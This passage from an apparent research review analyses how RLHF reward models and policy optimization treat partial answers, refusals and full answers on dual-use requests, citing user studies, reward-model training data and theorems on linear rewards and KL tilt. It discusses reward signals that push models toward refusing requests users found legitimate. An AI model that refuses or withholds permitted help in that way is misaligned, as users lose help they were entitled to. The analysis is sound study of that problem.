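All these methods assume that an annotator's label reflects a reasonably stable opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by finding cases where the same person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, ratings of near-identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in about a fifth of cases. One annotator rated the same neutral response to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers suggest that the response can seem either balanced or evasive, and that the rating depended on which view came to mind. Many compromise responses can be read both ways, so their labels may be especially unstable.

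Removing unreliable annotators could shift the labels in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, the more consistent annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher. Filtering out the least consistent annotators changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. If the same held for responses, filtering would favor refusals over partial answers. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering would improve reward models.

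Other disagreements arise because the question is unclear. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) note that annotators agree on only about 65% of binary comparisons in some datasets, and argue that many of these comparisons have no right answer until someone specifies the context. They propose giving the reward model that context, such as the criterion or a description of the user. They built more than 20,000 paired examples in which changing the context reverses the preferred response. Existing models sometimes ignored the added context, but a small model trained on these examples used it better than GPT-4 Turbo did. For HH-RLHF, the equivalent would be to tell the reward model which question the annotator had answered. This would make the criterion explicit, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each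 criterion.

Who should decide depends on why the developer is consulting annotators. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three possible reasons in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. Annotators may be standing in for the developer and applying its policy to new cases. They may be providing evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority of their own as representatives of the public.

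The meaning of a 55–45 split among annotators over a partial answer depends on their role. If they are applying company policy, the minority has probably misread it, and a majority vote is a sensible way to remove errors. If their judgments are evidence of what the community thinks, the split is the information the developer wants, and a majority vote discards it. If they have the authority to decide the question themselves, majority rule may be a fair way to settle it, but that claim needs a moral argument.

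Coyne complains that instructions rarely make annotators' role clear. He mainly recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and designing the process for each one according to its purpose. HH-RLHF did divide the questions, and its difficulties with partial answers came mostly from merging the labels afterwards. Separate labels are useful if the developer keeps them separate until it has decided how much harm to accept for a given amount of help. Otherwise, the trade-off depends on the number of labels of each kind. Since about 73% of HH-RLHF's comparisons concern helpfulness, pooling them for the same dual-use request would give a full answer a Borda score of 0.65, a partial answer 0.50 and a refusal 0.35, even if nobody had intended helpfulness to count for more.

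## How trained reward models score partial answers

Zheng and colleagues compared users' ratings of five response strategies with the behavior of nine language models and with the scores that five reward models and an LLM judge gave those strategies. They conclude that reward signals steer models away from partial compliance, which users preferred to all three forms of refusal. This conclusion is plausible, but the evidence that pairwise training is the cause is much weaker.

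### What users preferred

Each of the 480 participants asked four simulated chatbots two questions each and rated the responses, giving 3,840 ratings. The questions sounded neutral, but each came with a motive for the participant to imagine. For example, someone asking "How do vaccines work?" might be a medical student with an assignment or might be writing a speech that falsely calls vaccines harmful. GPT-4o had written the responses in advance. Each participant saw four responses that complied fully and one response using each of the other four strategies.

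The study's regressions imply these average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Strategy | Helpful | Ethically appropriate | Satisfying | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.38 | 5.96 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 5.34 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 4.25 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 4.51 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
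| Direct refusal | 1.70 | 3.60 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Partial compliance came second on every measure. Compared with full compliance, it worsened participants' ratings 16% to 41% as much as a direct refusal did. That range includes two further measures, how disturbed participants felt and how willing they were to use the chatbot again. Participants rated partial compliance slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, perhaps because they did not notice that anything was missing.

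However, full compliance came first throughout. A reward model that reproduced these ratings perfectly would never rank partial compliance first on these questions, and that would be correct, at least by the users' standards.

Participants gave little weight to harm when they judged the responses. The choice of strategy explained 22% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the user's motive explained 0.04%. Even among participants playing users with a malicious motive, full compliance scored 0.56 points above partial compliance and 1.66 above direct refusal in the regression. The researchers had screened all the responses for harmful content, so participants may have seen nothing wrong with sharing the information. Participants may also have stopped playing their roles, which the researchers could not check. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to requests where a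 full answer would be dangerous.

### What nine language models did

Zheng and colleagues next collected replies from nine models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. They used 45 neutral-sounding questions of their own (the QueryShift set, which includes the 20 from the user study) and 440 harmful-sounding requests from the CASE-Bench benchmark. Each model received every request once alone, once with an innocent motive and once with a malicious one. GPT-4o then sorted the replies into the five strategies.

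OLMo 2 held back most, the GPT-4 models gave the most direct refusals, and Claude tended to redirect. Partial compliance was the least common way of holding back, including when the user had a malicious motive.

The definition may explain some of this rarity, since a general answer that openly withholds details would probably count as redirection. A reply would also count as full compliance if GPT-4o missed its gaps. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and in Uppaal and colleagues' more recent study, high-level answers were much more common than refusals, though the prompts were different.

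The study also doesn't connect the nine models to the reward models it tested. Most of the nine come from companies that train with their own reward signals, so the low scores below can only suggest why partial compliance was rare.

### How the reward models ranked the strategies

The reward models and the LLM judge scored all five strategies for all 485 requests, again under the three conditions. On QueryShift, most of them favored full and partial compliance when the motive was innocent, but switched to direct and explained refusals when it was malicious. The human participants, by contrast, almost ignored motive.

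On CASE-Bench, QRM-Gemma and a reward model from the Tülu project ranked full compliance first regardless of motive, while the other scorers ranked it lower. On both sets of requests, partial compliance often ranked lowest of the four strategies short of full compliance. This is hard to reconcile with its popularity on innocent QueryShift questions, so the ranking probably varied a good deal between scorers.

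A partial answer that scores lowest of those four is *ranked last* only if full compliance, which isn't one of the four, also scores higher. If a reward model scores refusals highest on a malicious request, partial compliance next and full compliance lowest, the partial answer is *never first* but not ranked last. QRM-Gemma and the Tülu model are the most likely to rank it last, since both score full compliance highest on CASE-Bench. The study gives some support to the harshest sense of "penalized", but only for certain scorers and requests.

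The study better supports the claim that reward models *undervalue* partial compliance, because it includes human judgments to compare them with. But those judgments cover only 20 of the 485 requests, and none of the harmful-sounding ones. Each participant also rated at most one response to any question, so the study doesn't show how often people would choose a partial answer over a refusal.

Ratings of ethical appropriateness had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points around each strategy's average. If this variation follows a bell curve and is independent between ratings, a random rating of a partial answer is roughly estimated to be higher than one of a direct refusal 77% of the time, and lower than one of full compliance 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the partial answer should then score about 1.2 above the direct refusal and 0.4 below the full answer. A reward score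 0.5 below the direct refusal would imply that only 38% of people prefer the partial answer to the refusal, a large error compared with the estimated 77%.

Zheng and colleagues standardized each reward model's scores so that they could compare models. This keeps the order of the responses but removes the scale needed to turn a gap between two scores into a predicted vote. Anyone with the original scores could properly test whether the models undervalue partial answers by asking people to choose between pairs of these responses and comparing their choices with the models' predictions.

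### Is the Bradley–Terry loss responsible?

The six scorers learned to score responses in different ways:

- **Two Skywork models.** Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, used the standard Bradley–Terry loss.
- **Two Quantile Reward Models (QRMs).** Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, describes a two-step method. The first step predicts ratings for 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and safety, from datasets that rate each response separately. The second combines them using weights that depend on the prompt, and it learns those weights with the Bradley–Terry loss. Both steps use features from a language model that had already gone through Bradley–Terry training. Dorka tested the method on an earlier Llama model than the ones Zheng and colleagues used, so details may differ.
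- **One Tülu model.** *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) started from a 13-billion-parameter chat model and followed the same OpenAI procedure that Liu and colleagues cite for their loss. It therefore probably used Bradley–Terry too.
- **GPT-4o.** The LLM judge had no reward training for this task. Its prompt asked for a score from −3 to 3 and reserved the top score for a response that "perfectly balances safety and helpfulness".

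On CASE-Bench, scorers trained with the same loss function behaved differently. The Tülu model always ranked full compliance first, while the Skywork models did not. QRM-Gemma, which relies mainly on regression, also always ranked full compliance first. With so few scorers this proves little, but it suggests that the difference comes from the data rather than the loss.

Liu and colleagues also compared eight losses on the same data. Accuracy on safety comparisons ranged only from 91.8% to 94.0%, and the highest figure came from a loss that trains the model to classify each response separately as good or bad. Models trained with very different losses can therefore learn nearly the same preferences about safety. Each comparison had only two responses, so the results don't show where a third, partial answer would have ranked.

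### What the Skywork models learned from

The Skywork data show how a partial answer could end up with a low score. The first version contained about 82,000 pairs from four sources:

| Source | Pairs | How the preferred response was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | Another reward model scored it higher |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-4 judged it better |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People rated it more helpful |
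| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | It refused a harmful prompt or complied with a harmless one |

(Zheng and colleagues used a later version without about 5,000 of the Magpie pairs, which overlapped with a benchmark.)

None of the datasets used to train the Skywork models records people's choices between two responses. HelpSteer2 comes closest, but its annotators rated responses individually. A low score from a Skywork model is therefore weak evidence of what happens when developers train on human comparisons, even though the model uses the standard pairwise loss.

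The WildGuardMix pairs matter most here because they are the safety portion of the data. Every prompt is labeled harmful or harmless, and every response is labeled a refusal or compliance. The preferred response is always the refusal if the prompt is harmful and compliance if it is harmless. A partially compliant answer contains no refusal, so it would probably count as compliance and lose to a refusal when the prompt is harmful. A reward model that fitted these labels would therefore score a partial answer below a refusal when the user states a malicious motive, whichever loss function was used to train it.

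Liu and colleagues then found that training on all the adversarial pairs (those with prompts designed to be difficult) hurt the model's general performance more than it helped safety. They therefore kept only the pairs that an earlier version of the reward model already ranked correctly, which improved safety scores with almost no loss of performance elsewhere. But this filter probably removed many borderline cases, where a request is hard to classify as harmful or harmless and a partial answer is most useful.

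For each prompt, Magpie generated five responses, scored them with a reward model and kept only the best and the worst as a training pair. The three left out are intermediate in quality rather than in compliance, so the effect on partial answers is uncertain. Still, a reward model trained mostly on such pairs has few examples of a response ranked between two others.

### Vague answers and stated malice

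These partial answers may also have deserved their lower scores. GPT-4o wrote them under instructions to seem cooperative while being "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete". The prompt's example of partial compliance included little beyond the points that some processes involve chemical reactions and that the outcome depends on conditions. The instructions for full compliance, by contrast, called for a comprehensive answer with specific information.

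The study is a poor test of compromise responses in general. A good partial answer to a dual-use question can explain the principles clearly, say which details it omits and suggest where a legitimate user could get them, but the study's definition of partial compliance excludes such an answer. And for a question like "How do vaccines work?", a deliberately vague reply is just a bad answer.

Low quality can't be the whole explanation, since the participants saw answers written to the same instructions and still found them much more helpful than refusals. Perhaps people give credit for an attempt to answer, whereas a reward model that has learned to detect evasion does not. The participants and the reward models may also have been judging different things. Participants said how satisfied they would be as the person asking, while a reward model trained on safety labels has learned what a developer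 wants the model to say.

A user's dissatisfaction with a refusal is a weak reason against refusing when the user has said they want documents for identity theft. The disagreement between users and reward models is most worrying when the user's motive is innocent or unstated, because the user's satisfaction is then a reasonable guide to what the model should do. Researchers could separate the explanations for the low scores by writing partial answers of varying quality, including some that state what they omit, and testing whether the scores stay low.

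### Reward models trained on users' choices

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on preferences from chatbot users themselves, and their results point the other way. They used two datasets:

- **PRISM** has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 users, who scored responses from 1 to 100. The responses came from 21 different models.
- **Community** has about 137,000 pairs from 770 users. Each user picked the best of four responses from a single model, and the winner forms a pair with each of the other three.

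Community therefore records only first choices, so it shares plurality voting's bias against options that many people like second best.

The researchers trained 25 reward models on each dataset, using a version of the Bradley–Terry loss, to distinguish what the models had learned in general from what they had only memorized. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the models and absent for the other five. For each pair, the researchers calculated the average probability that each group gave to the user's actual choice. A large difference between the two averages indicates memorization.

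They then looked for features of the responses that predicted these probabilities. GPT-4.1 nano labelled each response for 16 behaviors, including full compliance, partial compliance, non-compliance and hedging. A small neural network used these labels and many other features to predict how well the reward models would do on each pair. SHAP, a standard attribution method, divided each prediction among the features.

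For PRISM, the slopes of these attributions were:

| Feature | Pairs where only one response has it | Slope when trained on the pair | Slope when not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 35.2% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| Partial compliance | 23.2% | +0.14 | +0.39 |
| Non-compliance | 1.7% | −0.07 | −0.12 |
| Disclaimer | 2.1% | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Commentary about itself | 11.9% | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Hedging | 28.8% | −0.02 | +0.01 |

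These slopes measure how a feature affects the reward models' accuracy in predicting the user's choice, not the scores they assign. A positive slope means that the models predict better when the chosen response has the feature and the rejected one lacks it, and worse when the reverse is true. A reward model that always scored partially compliant responses higher would be right whenever the user chose the partially compliant response and wrong whenever the user rejected it, so partial compliance would have a strongly positive slope. The +0.39 is therefore indirect evidence that the reward models tend to score partially compliant responses higher.

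On PRISM, partial compliance behaves like full compliance and unlike refusal. This counts against the idea that Bradley–Terry training inherently ranks partial answers last. The pattern is weaker on Community, with slopes of +0.08 for partial and +0.09 for full compliance on pairs outside the training data. Non-compliance has a large negative slope there, but only about 0.01% of pairs differ on it, too few to rely on.

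The results don't show whether partial answers score above or below full ones. The difference between 0.39 and 0.30 doesn't establish that partial compliance has a slight edge, because the labels don't divide responses into three separate groups. If every response were fully compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, the share of pairs differing on full compliance and the share differing on partial compliance could be at most 1.7 points apart. They are 12 points apart, so many responses must have had none of the three labels or more than one. It is therefore unclear what kind of response the partially compliant ones were usually compared with.

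The slopes also don't show whether the reward models value partial compliance correctly. If users usually prefer a response that at least tries to help, an accurate reward model would score it higher. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that the reward models favor such responses too strongly, because the effect is much larger on pairs the models had not trained on. In their interpretation, the models use compliance as a shortcut that works in most cases and have memorized the exceptions. If so, reward models trained on PRISM may overvalue partial answers when users would have preferred a refusal.

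### Reconciling the two studies

Both studies use a pairwise loss, but they differ in most other ways. PRISM users talked about whatever they liked, including controversial topics, and seldom had to choose between an answer and a refusal, while Zheng and colleagues used requests that sounded harmful or came with a malicious motive. The partial answers in PRISM were ordinary chatbot responses, not texts written to be vague. Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models had 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 billion in a check that gave similar results, while Zheng and colleagues' had between 8 and 27 billion.

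Even so, the results most likely differ because the labels came from different sources. Users in both studies preferred some help to none. Reward models trained on users' choices learned this preference, while the Skywork models learned from a rule to refuse harmful prompts. If this is right, a reward model trained on PRISM should score Zheng and colleagues' partial answers above the refusals, even when the motive is malicious. To test this, researchers would only need to run an existing set of responses through a new reward model.

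Labels from users would probably raise the scores of partial answers on dual-use requests, but they might raise the scores of full answers, including dangerous ones, even more, so they would not necessarily be better.

Verhoeven and colleagues found a problem that could affect partial answers even when the labels are good. Their reward models did best on training pairs where the user had a strong preference, but preference strength helped much less on new pairs. The researchers suggest that the models lower their training loss by widening the score gaps on pairs they already rank correctly, instead of learning the close cases. Comparisons between a partial answer and one of its neighbors are likely to be close, so their scores may be less reliable. The loss used on PRISM included a margin for strong preferences, which may partly explain the pattern, but the same pattern appeared on Community,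 where the loss had no margin.

### Hedged and neutral answers

Hedging had almost no effect in Verhoeven and colleagues' results, even though the two responses differed in hedging in more than a quarter of each dataset's pairs. The slopes on pairs outside the training data were +0.01 for PRISM and −0.05 for Community. This seems to conflict with Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models preferred a wrong answer stated without a hedge to the same answer with one.

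Both results can be true. Fein and colleagues changed only the hedge, but real responses also differ in length, accuracy and tone, and hedging may affect the score much less than these do. A small bias could still be important in training, because a model can learn to drop its hedges without changing anything else. In the terms used for partial answers, Fein and colleagues' experiment shows reward models undervaluing a hedge when the answer is wrong. Verhoeven and colleagues' data don't show them penalizing hedges in any of the three senses, but their method would probably miss a small effect.

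Disclaimers and comments by the chatbot about itself fared much worse than hedges on PRISM, with slopes of −0.21 and −0.22. "The evidence on this is mixed" is a hedge, while "As an AI, I don't have opinions" is a disclaimer. Both avoid a firm commitment, but only the hedge tells the user something about the question. If a study put them in one category, researchers could easily conclude that reward models penalize uncertainty, when the models are actually penalizing responses that change the subject to the chatbot.

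The same distinction may matter for contested questions. Verhoeven and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to find recurring differences between the chosen and rejected responses, and had GPT-5 describe them. On PRISM, the pairs that reward models predicted well, whether or not the models had trained on them, tended to involve long, neutral responses that did everything the user asked. This is a good sign for balanced answers, but length or compliance could explain the result just as well as neutrality. A neutral emotional tone, which the researchers measured separately, had a small positive slope on PRISM and a small negative one on Community.

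Users' choices were harder to predict when a response took a side on a political topic, even for reward models that had trained on the same pairs. Users choose such responses according to their own views, and the reward model has no information about those views. Adding that information would improve its predictions, but the model could then learn to reward agreement with the user, and a balanced answer would score lower than one that takes the user's side.

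## What linear scores and policy optimization do to a middle option

Labels probably explain most of how trained reward models treat partial answers, but the form of the reward also matters. Real reward models can't set each response's score independently, although the Borda result assumes they can. In the simplest case, no choice of parameters can rank a middle option first.

### Scores that are linear in a response's features

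The last layer of a reward model usually computes the score of a response $y$ as a weighted sum of numerical features, $\phi(y)$:

$$r(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y)$$

Training chooses the weights $\theta$. If the partial answer's features lie on the straight line between those of the refusal and the full answer, a share $\lambda$ of the way toward the full answer, then

$$r(\text{partial}) = \lambda\, r(\text{full}) + (1-\lambda)\, r(\text{refusal})$$

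The partial answer's score lies between the other two whatever the weights are. It can tie with them but can't come strictly first or last. Linearity can therefore cause the *never first* penalty, but it rules out the *ranked last* one.

In the earlier 45/40/15 example, the best fit with free scores puts the partial answer 0.23 above the full answer. If the partial answer's features are exactly halfway between those of the extremes, the best linear fit puts it 0.07 below the full answer. This counts as undervaluing the partial answer only because 15% of annotators like it best. If everyone's preferences were linear in the same features, nobody would rank it strictly first.

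Real networks can avoid this problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) points out that a linear reward can give three responses any combination of scores if their features don't lie on one line. A partial answer often has features that neither extreme has, such as a statement of what it leaves out. Halpern and colleagues add that developers often train the network that produces the features along with the final weights, so training can move the partial answer off the line.

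A partial answer close to the line can still be at a disadvantage. If only a slight vagueness distinguishes it, ranking it first requires a large positive weight on vagueness. That weight would also raise the scores of evasive answers to harmless questions. Annotators dislike those answers, so training may produce a smaller weight that leaves the partial answer in the middle.

### Reversing a unanimous preference

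If every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response should score higher. It does when each response's score can be set freely, but a linear reward can fail to score it higher, even when the reward minimizes the loss exactly and every annotator has ranked every response. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the Bradley–Terry loss and a broad class of other convex losses.

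A simplified version of their counterexample has three responses, A, B and C, with features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). For 60% of annotators, a response's value is the sum of its two features, so they rank A first and C last. The other 40% want as little of the first feature as possible and don't care about the second, so their ranking is reversed. The best fit gives the first feature a weight of about 0.27 and the second a weight of zero.

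Now add a slightly altered C, with features (−0.01, 0.02). The first group prefers it to the original because the sum has risen, and the second group prefers it because the first feature has fallen. The learned reward ignores the second feature, so it scores the altered version lower. (The full counterexample also adds near-copies of A and B, which keeps the best weights almost unchanged.)

Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the weights. When annotators disagree, large score differences add heavily to the training loss, so the weights can't grow large enough to satisfy every comparison. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different responses, have the most influence on the weights. The tiny difference between the two versions of C has almost no influence.

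The same reversal could happen with two versions of a partial answer, one of which says what it omits. Even if every annotator preferred the version that states its omissions, a linear reward might score it lower because few comparisons tested that difference. The theorem shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they occur.

The problem can still occur with more flexible rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with suitably bounded parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. Their counterexamples need more responses as the reward becomes more flexible. For polynomials, they need 8 responses at degree 2 and 112 at degree 10.

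They also note that complete agreement is unlikely among many annotators but more plausible among a few written principles. If each principle acts as a voter, a response that is both more helpful and less toxic than another could still score lower.

Taking a majority vote on each pair first doesn't help, because Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule based only on which side has the majority can reverse a unanimous preference. Better data might help. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under some further assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between paired responses are spread evenly across all directions of the feature space and are all the same size. Real datasets don't meet these conditions, but the result is a reason to collect comparisons between partial answers that differ in only one respect.

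### Adding helpfulness and safety

Developers who score helpfulness and safety separately often combine the scores as a weighted sum, which creates a similar obstacle. Suppose a full answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and a refusal scores the reverse. The table compares them with a weak partial answer that scores 0.4 on both and a strong one that scores 0.6 on both. The two weights add up to 1.

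| Weight on helpfulness | Full answer | Refusal | Weak partial answer | Strong partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

No weights select the weak partial answer, because one of the extremes always scores at least 0.5. The strong partial answer wins when the weight on helpfulness is between 0.4 and 0.6. A partial answer can win only if its helpfulness and safety add up to more than 1, which places it above the straight line joining the extremes. Adjusting the weights for each prompt, as the Quantile Reward Models do, cannot make an answer below the line win.

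The weak partial answer may still be a reasonable choice. It is *Pareto optimal* among the three, meaning that no alternative is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies if a policy must always respond to a given situation the same way. If policies can randomize, weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy.

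The weak partial answer, which scores 0.4 on both measures, is no longer Pareto optimal once randomizing is allowed, because tossing a coin between a full answer and a refusal gives an average of 0.5 on both.

The same happens with *Tchebycheff scalarization*, the method Qiu and colleagues prefer, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score. With equal weights, the weak partial answer beats both extremes because it falls short by 0.6 on each measure, while each extreme falls short by 1 on one of them. If the policy can randomize, the coin toss beats all three because it falls short by only 0.5 on each measure.

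How the developer scales the scores also matters. Taking the square root of every score leaves the full answer and the refusal where they are, but moves the weak partial answer from 0.4 to 0.63 on both measures, which is above the line. The ranking on each measure is unchanged. Unless the developer has a good reason to treat 0.4 as exactly two-fifths as good as 1, the weighted sum's verdict on a partial answer is partly arbitrary. (Multiplying helpfulness by safety also avoids the straight-line limit.)

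This geometry may not be the main obstacle in practice. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) accept in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that weighted sums reach only some trade-offs, but still use them. On continuous-control benchmarks, they found that the objectives pulled the model in opposing directions in 36% to 53% of training steps. They then applied the weights later in each update, so that the objectives canceled each other out less, and reached a wider range of trade-offs than earlier methods did. It is unclear whether the same holds for language models.

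### From scores to a policy

A reward affects users only through the policy that developers train on it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the formula, mentioned earlier, for the best policy under a KL penalty of size $\tau$. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ to a given prompt. With a Lagrange multiplier $\nu$ to make the probabilities sum to 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

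$$r(y) - \tau\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + 1\right) + \nu = 0$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

Halpern and colleagues call $1/\tau$ the *tilt strength*.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank the full answer first, the partial answer second and the refusal last, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. If the three appear equally often in the pool, the fitted scores are about 0.27 for the full answer, 0 for the partial answer and −0.27 for the refusal. Suppose also that the base policy seldom gives partial answers.

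| Response | Score | Base policy | Tilt strength 1 | Tilt strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.27 | 45% | 57% | 98.1% |
| Partial answer | 0 | 10% | 10% | 1.4% |
| Refusal | −0.27 | 45% | 33% | 0.4% |

Optimization makes the highest-scoring type of response more common, and here that type is one of the extremes. At a tilt strength of 10, partial answers become about a seventh as common as before, although nobody ranked them last. Refusals, which 40% of annotators like best, almost disappear.

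It can just as easily favor the middle. In the 45/40/15 example, where the partial answer scores highest, the same base policy and tilt strength give about 65% partial answers, 28% full answers and 7% refusals. If the base policy gave partial answers only 1% of the time and divided the rest equally, the optimized policy would give them about 14% of the time, despite their top score. To become more common than full answers, partial answers need a score lead of more than

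$$\tau \log\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{full})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{partial})}$$

With the original base policy, this is 0.15 at a tilt strength of 10 and 0.015 at 100.

A strong tilt also magnifies the effect of small minorities. In the earlier example with evenly divided annotators, the partial answer scored 0.10 above both extremes if 10% ranked it first and 5% last, and 0.10 below them if those figures were swapped. If the partial answer has a 10% share in the base policy, a tilt strength of 10 raises that share to 23% in the first case and lowers it to 4% in the second. A tilt strength of 100 raises it to more than 99.9% or lowers it to less than 0.001%.

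These calculations treat each type of response as a single text. In reality, partial answers vary in score, and because the scores are exponentiated, that variation raises their total share. If half the partial answers in the 60/40 example scored 0.3 and half scored −0.3, their average score would still be 0, but their share at a tilt strength of 10 would rise from 1.4% to about 13%, almost all of it from the higher-scoring half. Variation among full answers raises their share too, so partial answers gain only if their scores vary more than those of full answers.

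### Majority amplification and preference collapse

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe the effect on a single disagreement. If a share $p$ of people prefer one of two responses, the best policy chooses it with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, p^{1/\tau}$$

They report that developers typically set $\tau$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises each side's support to a power between 10 and 100. If the base policy gives both responses equally often and $\tau$ is 0.1, a response that 80% of people prefer appears 99.9999% of the time. A response that 51% prefer appears 60% of the time when $\tau$ is 0.1 and 98% of the time when it is 0.01.

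These figures hold only if the reward model reproduces the annotators' split exactly. Real reward models often don't, and some developers rescale the scores, so the same $\tau$ can have very different effects in two training runs. The amplification can also be useful. Slocum and colleagues note that if people disagree only because some make random mistakes, favoring the majority removes errors.

The base policy can distort the result even if the reward is perfect. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that at $\tau = 1$, the policy matches people's preferences only if the base policy produces the responses equally often. If people are evenly split but the base policy favors one response 99 to 1, the optimized policy will also favor it 99 to 1. They use the term *preference collapse* for the extreme case, in which the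 minority's preference practically disappears.

They then compared pairs of responses sampled from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the base policy gave one response nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that length is part of the cause, because each added word lowers a text's probability.

This is weaker evidence about types of response. Any one wording of a long partial answer may be very improbable even if the model often gives partial answers, since it can word them in thousands of ways. For compromise responses, the relevant quantity is the total probability of all those wordings.

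Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output, so that the policy matches the reward model's preferences. Their experiments used a modified version that keeps the text fluent. The divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences, where zero is a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, attribute the loss of diversity to the training objective, whatever algorithm optimizes it. The loss occurs under common settings, such as a weak KL penalty and several answers with equal rewards. When rewards are equal, the formula preserves the base policy's proportions, so a partial answer that ties with a full answer stays just as rare relative to it.

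Evidence is mixed on whether preference training narrows output in practice. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) cite a study in which RLHF reduced diversity in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. They also fine-tuned four models on people's survey answers. Before fine-tuning, answers from three of the models repeated 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people's answers did. With enough training data, all four models came close to the human rate of repetition.

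Developers could therefore probably make partial answers more common in the base policy by including more of them in the demonstrations. This would help most when partial answers already score well. If the base policy gave 30% partial answers and 35% of each extreme, partial answers would make up about 88% of responses after optimization at a tilt strength of 10 in the 45/40/15 example, but only 5% in the 60/40 example.

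### Mixing extremes is not compromising

A policy can represent both sides of a disagreement without ever giving a partial answer. For example, it could answer the same request fully half the time and refuse it the other half. A policy that compromises by always giving a partial answer can have the same average helpfulness and safety, but it gives everyone who makes the request partial help, while the first policy helps some people fully and refuses others.

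Under the mixed policy, chance may give one person a full answer and refuse another with the same legitimate need. Someone with bad intentions can ask again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of a full answer, five attempts produce at least one full answer 97% of the time. The average safety of a single reply therefore greatly overstates the policy's protection. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail protects better against repeated requests, provided the user can't assemble the missing information from several replies.

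Restoring diversity is therefore a poor way to get compromise responses. Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two terms, one for diversity and one for closeness to the base policy, so developers can make output more varied. Their method and Xiao and colleagues' method can both make the policy match a population's preferences. If the three responses in the 60/40 example were the only ones available, exact matching under Xiao and colleagues' method would give 43% full answers, 33% partial answers and 25% refusals. Partial answers would become more common, but a user who asked twice could still get a refusal and then a full answer.

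The *maximal lottery* can also mix responses. It chooses probabilities so that the resulting mixture does not lose, on average, to any other in a majority comparison. According to Halpern and colleagues, it spreads probability over several responses when majorities form a cycle, but always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. It therefore always gives the partial answer in the 45/40/15 example and the full answer in the 60/40 example. When annotators are evenly divided and every pair ties, always giving the partial answer and mixing the extremes both qualify as maximal lotteries.

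Researchers can detect random mixing by sampling many replies to the same prompt. Zheng and colleagues took only one reply per prompt, which isn't enough because a model that chose at random could look the same as one that sorted requests consistently. OpenAI compared o3's replies to two differently worded prompts, so the switch from full compliance to refusal isn't evidence of random mixing.

### Training with a limit on harm

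*Safe RLHF* (2023) trains separate models to score helpfulness and harm, then maximizes average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Instead of using fixed weights, it raises the weight on harm during training when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers it when the policy is below the limit.

For any fixed weight on the constraint, though, the method maximizes a weighted sum, so the straight-line limit still applies. Suppose the constraint requires an average safety of at least 0.5. If the only partial answer scores 0.4 on both measures, the best policy without a KL penalty splits evenly between full answers and refusals, for an average helpfulness of 0.5. Using the partial answer at all would lower the average helpfulness achievable under the constraint.

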